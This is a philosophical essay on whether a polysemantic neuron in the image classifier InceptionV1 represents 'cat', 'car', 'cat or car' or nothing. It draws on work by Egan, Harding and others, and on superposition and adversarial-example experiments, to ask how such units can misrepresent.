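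Neuroscientists nevertheless assign several contents to one state, as they did with motion and color in the experiment on monkeys. Hacohen and Vishne argue that a state can have several contents only if it has each one relative to a different standpoint. Someone could be married to X under one country's law and to Y under another's, even if both countries ban bigamy. If the countries merged and kept the ban, neither marriage would hold, so each marriage depends on one country taken alone. Similarly, the well-known drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck represents to a viewer only the animal they see it as.

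For a brain state, the two standpoints might be two functions that natural selection produced, or two effects on later parts of the brain. But both functions exist, and Hacohen and Vishne argue that nothing in nature singles out one of them. Appealing to a separate selection process for each function doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because there are still two processes. Researchers, however, can single out one function by concentrating on it, so their interests help to fix what the state represents, even though the functions themselves are objective. Hacohen and Vishne extend this conclusion to brain states with only one content, because they want a single account of neural representation.

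If the argument works for 4e:55, the neuron can have two contents, but only relative to what researchers are studying. It represents "cat" relative to a study of how the network recognizes cats, and "car" relative to a study of how it recognizes cars. The argument also allows the neuron to have the single content "cat or car", and gives no reason to prefer either description.

### Whether anyone has to choose

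The claim that representing X means representing only X is ambiguous. It could mean that "cat", "car" and "cat or car" are different contents, each with its own correctness condition, or that no state has more than one content. The point about error supports only the weaker claim, that the contents are different. Firing at a car is incorrect for the content "cat" but may be correct for the content "car", just as a remark with a double meaning can be true in one sense and false in the other. We would need some other reason to think that having one content excludes having another.

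Hacohen and Vishne also point out that a viewer can't see the rabbit and the duck at the same time. But that is a fact about human vision, and the three-neuron layer described earlier can register a cat and a car at once.

Even if each content needs its own standpoint, a naturalist, who thinks that facts about content are objective, can deny that anyone has to choose between them. Someone's marriage to X under one country's law doesn't depend on a historian's decision to study that country, just as the throat's function in breathing doesn't depend on a biologist's decision to study only breathing. Another country's law doesn't undo the marriage either. Merging the countries would change the law, but we can state the facts under both laws together without merging the countries. Saying that the marriage depends on one country "alone" should mean only that this country's law is enough to settle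 it.

Hacohen and Vishne could reply that the question "What does this state represent?" has no single answer until someone picks a standpoint. That may be true, but the standpoint then determines only which fact a researcher reports, and what they report is still a fact.

Some naturalistic theories do not limit a state to one content. In *Content is pragmatic*, Frances Egan (2020) quotes and criticizes Shea's condition for content, which is roughly that a component represents C if it carries information about C that directly helps explain how the system performs its task. This condition allows the component to represent D as well.

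On the looser notion of representation that Baker and colleagues describe, an edge-detecting cell plausibly represents an edge, a boundary between two objects and an element of some texture at the same time. Hacohen and Vishne could fairly say that they mean a different notion, because this one doesn't allow for error. But a state with two contents does allow for error if each content has its own correctness condition.

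The argument therefore doesn't rule out the two-content reading, as long as objective facts provide the two standpoints. For 4e:55, these facts might be that cat images and car images contributed separately during training, or that later neurons use the signal in different ways. Without such facts, only researchers' interests would distinguish the two contents.

### Ambiguous words and general words

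The term "polysemantic" suggests a comparison with words, which can cover several kinds of thing in different ways. Some words have related senses, as when "mouth", used of a person, came to be used of a river. Others have unrelated meanings, such as "bat", which names a flying animal and a wooden club. A general word has a single meaning that covers many cases. *Against Disjunctive Properties* (Meinertsen, 2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Louise Antony, in which German speakers can use "Kuh" for a cow or a bull, whereas English speakers may need to say "cow or bull".

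The disjunctive reading treats the neuron like a general word, which has one meaning that covers different things, while the two-content reading treats it like "bat", which has separate meanings. "Mouth" also has separate meanings, but we can explain why they share a word.

InceptionV1's dog-head neurons resemble general words, since "dog head" covers heads facing either way. So do 4e:55's responses to cat faces and cat legs, because "cat" covers both. But the combination of cats and cars is more like "bat", which has unrelated meanings. If the responses share a neuron because of superposition or chance, the explanation doesn't depend on cats and cars being alike. "Mouth", whose meanings are related, would be a better comparison if the neuron first responded to cats' eyes and then came to respond to headlights because they look similar.

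One way to test whether a word is ambiguous is to see if we can use it to count different things together. A farmer with one cow and one bull has two cattle, but someone who owns a flying animal and a wooden club doesn't have "two bats", except as a joke. The simplified cat-and-car neuron's output doubles when a cat is beside a car, much as we count a cow and a bull as two cattle. This isn't evidence that cats and cars fall under one content, because the neuron adds up its inputs whatever they are.

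The comparison also fails because words have speakers. Someone who says "bat" usually means one of the two things, and the listener uses the context to work out which. A wrong guess doesn't change what the speaker meant. The closest thing a network has to a speaker's intention is the weight through which an input made the neuron fire, but a weight is not an intention. The closest thing to a listener is a later neuron that combines this neuron's output with others. If a later neuron supports "cat" when there is only a car, that counts as a misunderstanding only if 4e:55 already meant "car" on that occasion, which is what the comparison was supposed to explain.

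The comparison with the word "bat" shows how one vehicle could carry two contents, but not that 4e:55 does. It may even support the view that 4e:55 has no content, because the sound "bat" means nothing apart from any language or speaker, and 4e:55 might likewise mean nothing apart from the rest of its layer.

### Whether cats and cars share a property

Another argument against the disjunctive reading is that "cat or car" does not pick out a genuine property for the neuron to represent. Philosophers who discuss disjunctive properties usually distinguish *abundant* properties, which exist for every description we can make up, from *sparse* properties, the relatively few that mark real similarities and differences. Everyone in this debate accepts that being a cat or a car is an abundant property. Meinertsen, building on the work of David Armstrong, argues that no disjunctive property is sparse.

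Three of Meinertsen's arguments are relevant here:

- If an apple is red, its being red is enough to make it true that the apple is red or green. We don't need an extra property of being red-or-green to explain why the statement is true.
- If one object has charge C but not mass M, and another has mass M but not charge C, then both are "C or M". But they don't have anything in common as a result.
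- An object with charge C repels objects with a similar charge. Being "C or M" adds nothing to what it can do.

A cat excites neuron 4e:55 because of features such as whiskers and fur, and the fact that the cat is also "a cat or a car" adds nothing to this explanation. If a state can represent only sparse properties, then 4e:55 can't mean "cat or car".

But there is little reason to limit content in this way. David Lewis, whose distinction between sparse and abundant properties Meinertsen uses, thought that we need abundant properties to describe what people believe and want. Someone who hears a thump in the driveway can wonder whether it was a cat or a car without supposing that the two have anything in common. The limit would also exclude ordinary contents such as "cat", because Armstrong expected to find sparse properties in fundamental physics, if anywhere, and "cat" is not one of its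 terms.

A more moderate proposal is that naturalness comes in degrees and that, other things being equal, a more natural property is a better candidate for content. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* traces how natural properties became central to Lewis's thinking about language in the 1980s. Philosophers now call such properties "reference magnets". David Chalmers finds the idea interesting but sees little reason to accept its radical versions, on which content depends largely on the world and hardly at all on the mind that has it.

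Suppose we score each candidate for 4e:55 by adding a bonus for naturalness to its correlation with the neuron's firing. In the earlier example, the correlations were 0.89 for "cat or car", 0.70 for "car" and 0.55 for "cat". "Car" scores higher than the disjunction only if its bonus exceeds the disjunction's by more than 0.19, and the idea of naturalness doesn't determine how large the bonuses should be. If "cat" and "car" get equal bonuses, "cat" always scores lower than "car", and if "car" scored highest, every firing at a cat with no car present would be a mistake. So naturalness can count against the disjunction, but it can't by itself give the neuron two contents.

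It is not a complete answer to the original disjunction problem either. "Dog" is more natural than "dog or fox", but zoologists place both animals in the dog family, and "member of the dog family" is a legitimate kind. The content could therefore widen to include foxes without becoming disjunctive.

### Cows, bulls and a pigeon

Antony defends disjunctive properties with the example of cows and bulls. Both belong to the same species, so "cow or bull" corresponds to a real similarity, even though English needs a disjunction to express it. Meinertsen replies that this is not a counterexample to Armstrong's argument, which concerns distinct, simple properties, because being a cow and being a bull are not distinct in the relevant way. Whoever is right, the example gives little support for assigning 4e:55 a disjunctive content unless cats and cars share a visual pattern. It is more relevant to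 the dog-head neurons.

Alan Penczek gives a closer example, in which a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red objects and also at triangular ones. She sees a red triangle and pecks. According to Penczek, a property of an object causes an event if the event would not have happened had the object lacked that property. Sophie would still have pecked if the object had been triangular but not red, or red but not triangular. She would not have pecked if it had been neither. So being red-or-triangular passes the test, but being red and being triangular each fail it.

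A cat beside a car has the same effect on the simplified neuron, which still fires if either one is removed but not if both are. When the cat is alone, however, "cat" also passes the test. Penczek thinks the disjunctive explanation is still better when Sophie sees something red that isn't triangular, because it includes more of what she learned. We could say the same about 4e:55, but Sophie learned the two responses separately, so her training fits two contents at least as well as one.

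Meinertsen objects that Penczek has shown only that disjunctive properties appear in causal explanations, not that they cause anything. Appearing in explanations may be enough for the disjunctive reading. If we assign content to a neuron in order to explain how the network behaves, a content that appears in good explanations doesn't also need to correspond to a sparse property. The disjunctive reading then depends on whether treating cats and cars alike explains anything. If Sophie gets grain for pecking at either kind of object, both are signs of grain, which gives her a reason to treat them alike. InceptionV1's labels provide no such reason to treat cats and cars alike.

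The metaphysical arguments therefore only weakly support the two-content and no-content readings. They make "cat or car" a less attractive content, but they don't rule it out.

### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that there is a fact about content for a theory to discover. Egan accepts that vehicles of content are real and have causal effects. A scientific theory of how they work describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the structures and steps it uses to do so, and how its states correlate with things in the normal environment. Egan argues that these facts are enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Egan treats content as a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability researchers set out to explain, such as seeing or grasping.

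In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a 2025 book, Egan adds that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, and applies this to the frog in a reply to a reader. A researcher might say that the frog's state means "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how its visual mechanism works.

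This view allows any of the three readings of 4e:55, depending on the purpose. An engineer who reuses the neuron in a braking system might say it means "cat or car". Someone who wants to know why a photograph was labelled "tabby" might say it means "cat", and someone investigating a label for a type of car might say "car". A programmer who only wants the network to run faster doesn't need to assign the neuron any content. Without a gloss, the neuron represents neither cats nor cars. This claim is broader than the no-content reading, because Egan would say the same about directions and whole layers.

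Egan does allow one kind of content that doesn't depend on the environment, which is *mathematical content*. In a mechanism that adds, the inputs represent numbers and the output represents their sum. On this account, 4e:55 represents the value of a weighted sum, with negative values replaced by zero. This content is the same whether a cat, a car or a raccoon is present. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that it deserves to be called content, because it requires only that we can map a mathematical description onto the system's states.

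Egan mainly argues that the facts about a system don't determine its content. Shea tries to settle the frog case by choosing the correlation that most directly explains how the frog gets nutrients. A correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that such things are usually nutritious, whereas a correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. Egan replies that the frog exploits both correlations equally, and that the preference for a shorter explanation is ours. Shea insists that the relations behind such explanations are objective, but Egan complains that there are too many objective relations to choose from.

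This argument, like Fodor's objection to selection, is strongest when the candidates nearly always occur together, as "cat" and "whiskered, furry pattern" do. Cats and cars usually appear separately, so the choice between "cat" and "cat or car" might depend on facts about the network rather than on which explanation we find convenient.

Orlandi objects more generally that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide what they represent. Some attributions are better than others because of how the mechanism works, the system it belongs to and its environment. The same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Retraining InceptionV1's later layers to stop a vehicle could likewise objectively change the content of 4e:55.

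Other critics doubt that vehicles and content can have such different statuses. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content belongs in the theory, and note that researchers find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with a stimulus or with behavior. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees about how researchers find vehicles but says that the stimulus is one of the objective factors that determine content, not content itself. On Egan's view, a researcher studying 4e:55 could use photographs of cats to find a cat direction in the layer without first deciding that the direction means "cat". However, Mace argues that views like Egan's also face indeterminacy about vehicles, so moving from neurons to directions may not help them.

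### A defense of content

The most direct reply to Egan accepts Egan's standards and argues that some content meets them. To belong to the theory, content must be *essential*, meaning that scientists use it to distinguish kinds of states and that changing it would change the system. It must also be *naturalistic*, meaning that something other than researchers' convenience determines it. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that the content in Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in monkeys meets both conditions.

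Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the color and texture of the skin. They found that a cell's response depends on a dot product:

response ∝ s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₅₀x₅₀

Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but all of them compute a dot product between the x's, which describe the face, and the s's, which describe what the cell responds to. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguished the two types by their content, since the mathematical function was the same.

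Neurons in a layer of InceptionV1 are in the same situation, since they all do the same arithmetic with different weights and constants. Egan could reply that different weights make different functions, so we don't need content to tell the neurons apart. Heemskerk considers this reply and answers that no mathematical principle explains why a brain cell has its particular values, which researchers get by measuring its responses to faces. This answer is weaker for an artificial neuron, because researchers can read its weights from a file without showing it any photographs. They do have to mention cats and cars to explain why those weights help the network classify photographs, but Egan would count that as a fact about correlations with the environment.

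The more useful part of Heemskerk's argument for 4e:55 is its limit on content. Heemskerk requires that the system itself be able to detect the content and that later parts of the system be able to decode it, because researchers can often extract information from a brain area that the rest of the brain can't. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue. A researcher can easily tell these rates apart, but if every later cell treats any rate above 50 as 50, the brain can't, so the difference is not part of what the cell represents for the brain.

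This requirement counts against assigning two contents to the neuron's output alone, since a later neuron that receives the same output for a cat and a car can't recover "cat" from it. The later neuron could more easily recover "cat or car", and the consumers in the aided classifier could recover "cat" and "car" by combining the outputs of two neurons. Heemskerk's view therefore favors the disjunctive reading for the neuron alone, and separate contents for a larger part of the layer.

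Heemskerk also requires precise technical descriptions of content. In Chang and Tsao's study, "shape" means particular arrangements of marked points on a face. The study gives no such definition of "face", so Heemskerk regards it as only a gloss. By that standard, "cat or car" is also a gloss, and researchers would have to replace it with a measurable description of the whiskers, fur and shiny surfaces that excite neuron 4e:55.

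Such a description might still have a single content, even if it read like a list. The most important shape dimension in Chang and Tsao's study combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. No everyday word describes that combination, but the researchers treated it as one dimension because those features tend to vary together from face to face. Whiskers and shiny car fronts don't vary together in photographs, so the same reason doesn't apply to them.

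## Whether such a neuron can misrepresent

How often 4e:55 is wrong depends on what content it has, if any. The earlier example, in which the neuron fires 25,970 times across a million images, gives a rough idea of how much the three readings differ.

### Counting the errors

On the disjunctive reading, a firing is a mistake only when there is neither a cat nor a car. This happens 970 times, so about 4 per cent of the neuron's firings are mistakes. If an output of zero means "no cat or car", the neuron makes another 5,000 mistakes by staying silent for 1,000 cats and 4,000 cars. Whether silence means anything depends on how later neurons use it. In the aided classifier, for example, the cat consumer relies on the separate car neuron being silent when there is no car.

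On the two-content reading, if a neuron carried both contents every time it fired, it would falsely represent a car when it fired at a lone cat, and a cat when it fired at a lone car. Each of the 25,970 firings in the example would have at least one false content, so something must determine which content the neuron carries on each occasion.

The content of a firing of 4e:55 could depend on the route by which the neuron was excited, so that a firing that comes through the car weight means "car". Or it could depend on the context, so that the firing means "car" if the separate car neuron is active and "cat" if it is not. These proposals disagree when a car excites 4e:55 but the car neuron fails to respond. If the route fixes the content, 4e:55 is right and only the car neuron has failed. If the context does, the firing means "cat" and is wrong because the car neuron failed.

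The first verdict seems better, because nothing about 4e:55 or its inputs has changed. But the route does not always give an answer. A shadow might excite the cat-face and car-front detectors equally, and then it is unclear whether the neuron has misrepresented the shadow as a cat face or as a car front. On the view Hacohen and Vishne defend, the content depends on the researcher's focus, so whether a firing counted as an error would also depend on what the researcher was studying.

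On the no-content reading, the neuron cannot misrepresent anything, though it can contribute to an error. Similarly, a misprinted letter that turns "cat" into "car" can make a sentence false without being false itself.

### A horse detector that fires at cows

A neuron that has one meaning but sometimes activates in error could look just like a polysemantic neuron. Wentworth and Petersen's *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025) explains this to interpretability researchers with a version of Fodor's problem. Suppose a network has an internal vector that means "horse", and a cow at night sometimes activates it. When that happens, the network has mistaken a cow for a horse, but a researcher who lists what activates the vector will find horses and a few cows, and may well call it polysemantic.

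Wentworth and Petersen tell the two apart by what training optimized the vector to do. If training shaped it to activate at horses, activating at a cow is a mistake. They conclude that researchers need to study the pressures in training as well as the finished network. Wentworth isn't sure that function is the right account of error, but thinks it at least addresses the problem, unlike correlations.

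Their proposal suggests several ways to distinguish an erring unit from a polysemantic one:

- Improve the viewing conditions. If the cow activates the horse vector only because the picture is dark, brightening the picture should stop it. Cars excite 4e:55 in good light.
- Continue training with correct labels. As in the earlier test for foxes, errors on the doubtful images should weaken a mistaken response but maintain a useful one.
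- Look at the answers. An erring horse detector should make the network more likely to label the cow "horse". If 4e:55 is polysemantic and later layers can separate its two uses, a car should mainly raise the labels for cars.

These tests can give different results. A commenter on the post points out that later parts of a network may correct a detector's mistakes. The cow would then activate the horse vector without affecting the label, and training would do little to remove the response. If training never favored the response to cows, that response is still a mistake by the standard of function, even though it does no harm.

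The same commenter distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a sparse autoencoder's cat direction also activates on raccoons, the classifier's cat detector may be misrepresenting raccoons as cats, or the autoencoder may have found a slightly wrong direction. Switching the direction on and off would help show which is happening, because an artifact of the autoencoder should have little effect on the classifier's labels.

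Another commenter doubts that training has to give any single component a simple function. A network could recognize objects perfectly using components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them, suitably arranged. Only the combination would have the function of detecting horses. This supports the no-content reading of such components, and we would have to look for errors in the combination.

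### False predictions

A third commenter rejects the appeal to training and argues that the error lies in the predictions that follow. Suppose a cow at night activates an observer's horse neuron, and the observer then points a flashlight at the animal. If the observer expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the neuron means. If the observer confidently expected a horse, the prediction was false, so the neuron's activation was a mistake.

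The commenter objects to appeals to function partly because people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, even though the difference doesn't particularly matter for survival. This objection is stronger against theories that derive functions only from evolution than against those that allow functions to come from learning, since a person can learn to tell stars from comets.

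InceptionV1 labels each image from a single view, so its only predictions are those labels. The test is easier to apply to a network that removes noise from pictures, an example Wentworth and Petersen also mention. If such a network restores a noisy picture of a cow as a horse, a researcher can compare the result with the clean original and see exactly what the network got wrong.

The commenter's proposal moves the problem from the neuron to the output, because a prediction must have a content before it can be false. This is acceptable for a classifier, because people decided what the labels mean. But a false prediction doesn't show which part of the network caused the error. For example, the aided classifier can support "cat" because its separate car neuron failed to detect a car.

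### An error in a layer

Some errors can arise even when every neuron works as usual. In the pentagon that training produced in Elhage and colleagues' small network, five directions lie 72 degrees apart in a plane. Let them stand for cat, dog, car, boat and bird, in that order around the pentagon. To find out how strongly a property is present, the network measures the layer's activity along that property's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a formula for the result:

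reading for j = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the true strength of property j, and vⱼ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The sum is the interference from the other properties. In the pentagon, a property of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each of its two neighbors and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two.

| What is present | Cat | Dog | Car | Boat | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
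| Cat | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Cat and dog | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Cat and car | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Dog at strength 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only a cat is present, a threshold of 0.31 removes the false readings for dog and bird. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that networks can learn such thresholds as negative constants, but that these work only while the total interference stays small. When a cat and a car are both present, the reading for dog is 0.62, which is above the threshold, and the readings for cat and car fall to 0.19, which is below it. The network therefore registers an absent dog and misses both the cat and the car.

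Later layers cannot correct this from the layer's activity alone. The cat and car directions add up to the dog direction at strength 0.62, so the layer is in exactly the same state as it would be for a weakly present dog. The layer also has no other state for a cat and a car without a dog. Anywhere in the plane, the readings for cat and car add up to 0.62 times the reading for dog, so both can pass the threshold only if the reading for dog is more than 1.

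Five of the ten possible pairs of properties cause this kind of error. Training can tolerate it if the properties seldom occur together.

### Misrepresentation or noise

A cat and a car of the same strengths always produce the false reading for dog, so it isn't random noise. "Noise" can also mean activity with no content. That seems right for the readings of 0.31, which the threshold removes before they can affect anything. But the reading of 0.62 passes the threshold and can raise the label "dog", so it isn't noise in this sense either.

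On a correlational account, the dog direction could mean "dog, or cat with car", which would make the reading correct. The training error counts against this because it compares the output for dog with the actual strength of dog, which is 0 here, and has no term for "cat with car". Any image like this in the training data would push the false output down, so the reading is a mistake by the standard of function.

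Some function theorists would hesitate to call this misrepresentation because nothing has malfunctioned. The layer did what it was trained to do, but the image was unusual. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) allows that a change in the inputs can make a representation incorrect without any malfunction, but notes that supporters of Neander's kind of teleosemantics will usually disagree.

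If later layers use the reading to support "dog", misrepresentation seems the better description, because it explains why the network gives that particular wrong answer. The error belongs to the dog direction, not to either of the layer's two neurons, which together also store the other four properties.

### Harding's criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property:

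- *Information*: the part's activity carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and describes how to test each one. The tests use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activity. If a probe predicts the property well for new inputs, the activity carries information about it.

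To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher makes an *ablate* intervention, which changes the activity so that probes become less certain about that property while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the network does use the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a language model that loses the information about whether a noun is singular should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities, not switch to "was".

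To test for misrepresentation, a researcher makes a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the truth and again leaves other properties alone. If the output improves as expected, the activity had misrepresented the property. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that representation from verb to noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

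Harding applies the criteria to language models, but we can try them on the simplified cat-and-car neuron, which outputs 5 for a lone cat or a lone car. Its output carries information about cats, since firing raises the probability of a cat from 0.01 to 0.35 in the example of a million images. The test for use is harder to carry out because the output is a single number, and any change to it that makes a probe less certain about cats also affects the probe's predictions about cars.

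"Cat or car" has a similar problem. If cats and cars never appear together, the probability of "cat or car" is the sum of their separate probabilities, so it can't change while both stay the same. A researcher could make "cat or car" testable on this neuron by letting the separate probabilities change, since cats and cars are parts of the disjunction, but that gives the disjunction special treatment.

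With that allowance, we can test for error by setting the neuron's output to 0 when it fires at a car or a raccoon. The table shows the results for the three small networks from the discussion of later layers. The raccoon makes the neuron output 4.

| Network | Car, before | Car, after | Raccoon, before | Raccoon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Brakes 3 | Brakes 0 | Brakes 2 | Brakes 0 |
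| Unaided classifier | Cat 3, car 3 | Cat 0, car 0 | Cat 2, car 2 | Cat 0, car 0 |
| Aided classifier | Cat 0, car 5 | Cat 0, car 0 | Cat 4, car 0 | Cat 0, car 0 |

When the input is a car, silencing the neuron makes the braking network and the aided classifier perform worse, so its response to the car is not a mistake in either network. In the unaided classifier, silencing it removes both a wrong label and a right one, so the test is inconclusive. When the input is a raccoon, silencing the neuron helps both classifiers but not the braking network, which should stop for raccoons. The same response can therefore be an error in one network and correct in another. This fits Harding's approach, which treats representation as relative to a task.

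These interventions can also show where an error occurred, which a false prediction alone could not. Suppose again that the separate car neuron misses a car, so the aided classifier supports "cat" at strength 5. Silencing the cat-and-car neuron removes the wrong label but leaves no label. Setting the car neuron to 5 removes "cat" and restores "car" at strength 5, which shows that the mistake was in the car neuron.

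### Correcting a direction

These tests work better on directions than on single neurons. In the three-neuron layer from the discussion of sparse autoencoders, a cat beside a car produces the activity (6, 4, 4). Subtracting the cat's contribution, (3, 4, 0), leaves (3, 0, 4), which is what a car alone produces. If this lowers the network's scores for cat labels but doesn't change its scores for car labels, the network was using the cat direction as a signal for cats. Lowering only the first neuron's output from 6 to 3 would not specify whether to remove the cat or the car, since each contributes 3.

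Even here, the overlap between directions complicates the test. A probe that measures the layer's activity along the car direction gives 6.8 before the subtraction and 5 afterwards, but a probe that measures only the third neuron gives the same result both times. Harding requires the output of every plausible probe for the other properties to stay roughly constant, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information. That may be difficult when many directions overlap.

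The raccoon produces (2.4, 3.2, 0), a cat reading of 4. If subtracting this vector stops the network from supporting "cat", the direction had misrepresented the raccoon as a cat. Fodor's dependence test could not give this result without someone choosing which edits to count. Harding's test also involves a choice, because the researcher must say which property to correct. For the property "cat or raccoon", the reading is already true and needs no correction. The test excludes this wider content only because the task gives cats and raccoons different labels.

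In the pentagon, a *correct* intervention would reduce the dog reading from 0.62 to 0. The cat and car readings, already below the threshold at 0.19, would also fall to 0. The network would still miss the cat and the car, but the false label "dog" would disappear, so by Harding's test the direction had misrepresented a dog as present.

### Whether representation requires error

Some philosophers would not require that a representation be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives conditions for representation that do not mention error. On this account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. If these conditions are enough, 4e:55 could represent something even if it could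 never misrepresent it.

Yetman argues that correct and incorrect representation do not by themselves explain success and failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as useful as a perfect map to someone who drives only on highways. Someone who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that cannot be false.

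The map examples show that a false representation can be harmless and a true one can be misused. They don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the first map is still wrong about the side streets. As for knowledge, a belief that counts as knowledge could usually have been false, and would then have been a mere belief. The first map is a better objection to Harding's *test*, which would miss the error because correcting the side streets would not improve the driver's route.

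If 4e:55 could not misrepresent anything, it would also be harder to decide what it represents. Its firing carries information about cats, cars and "cat or car", and in a suitable network it might help with behavior related to each. All three could meet Yetman's conditions for being its contents.

### Creating false readings

If a network uses a reading, making the reading false should change what the network does. Researchers can insert a false reading directly, as they did when they forced a language model's Golden Gate Bridge direction to stay active. The effect also has to fit what the reading is about. Williams and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lindsey, at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models can report on states that researchers inject into them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) showed that the results establish only that a model can notice that something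 has been injected, not that it has direct access to what the injected state is about. A model could notice the disturbance from an injected cat signal without treating the signal as a sign of a cat.

A less direct method is an adversarial attack, which makes a small change to the input that alters the network's answer but not the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether such attacks exploit the kind of interference found in the pentagon. They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, and made the networks compress that evidence into fewer numbers than there were classes. They could recalculate the correct answer after each attack, so they could tell whether the network's answer was wrong or the correct class had changed.

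They predicted the most effective attack from the directions alone. This attack changes each piece of evidence according to how its direction overlaps with the difference between the original class and the target. A standard search program found very similar attacks. The average similarity, where 1 means an identical direction, was 0.97 for six classes stored in two numbers and 0.92 for ninety stored in thirty. When there were as many numbers as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

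The researchers then attacked image classifiers that had a similar bottleneck just before the final labels. In one case, an attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". For classifiers with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on such uninvolved classes was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. The classifiers with the narrowest bottleneck were also less accurate on ordinary images, at 59 per cent compared with 89 per cent for the widest. The effect also occurred in classifiers without a bottleneck, where increasing the weight decay during training raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

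Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store up to 100 properties in 20 numbers and then recover them. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except when the networks stored properties in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs made them harder to attack and reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in. The autoencoders copied the activity of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition, though such training might also make a network's activity easier to copy for some other reason.

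These experiments are good evidence that interference can produce false readings and that wrong answers follow. But an attack changes many readings at once, so a wrong answer does not show which one caused it. Harding's *correct* intervention would be more precise. A researcher could attack an image, restore one reading to its original value, and see whether the right label returns. Stevinson and colleagues chose the final labels because the direction for each class is known. To do the same for 4e:55, researchers would first have to find the cat and car directions in mixed4e.
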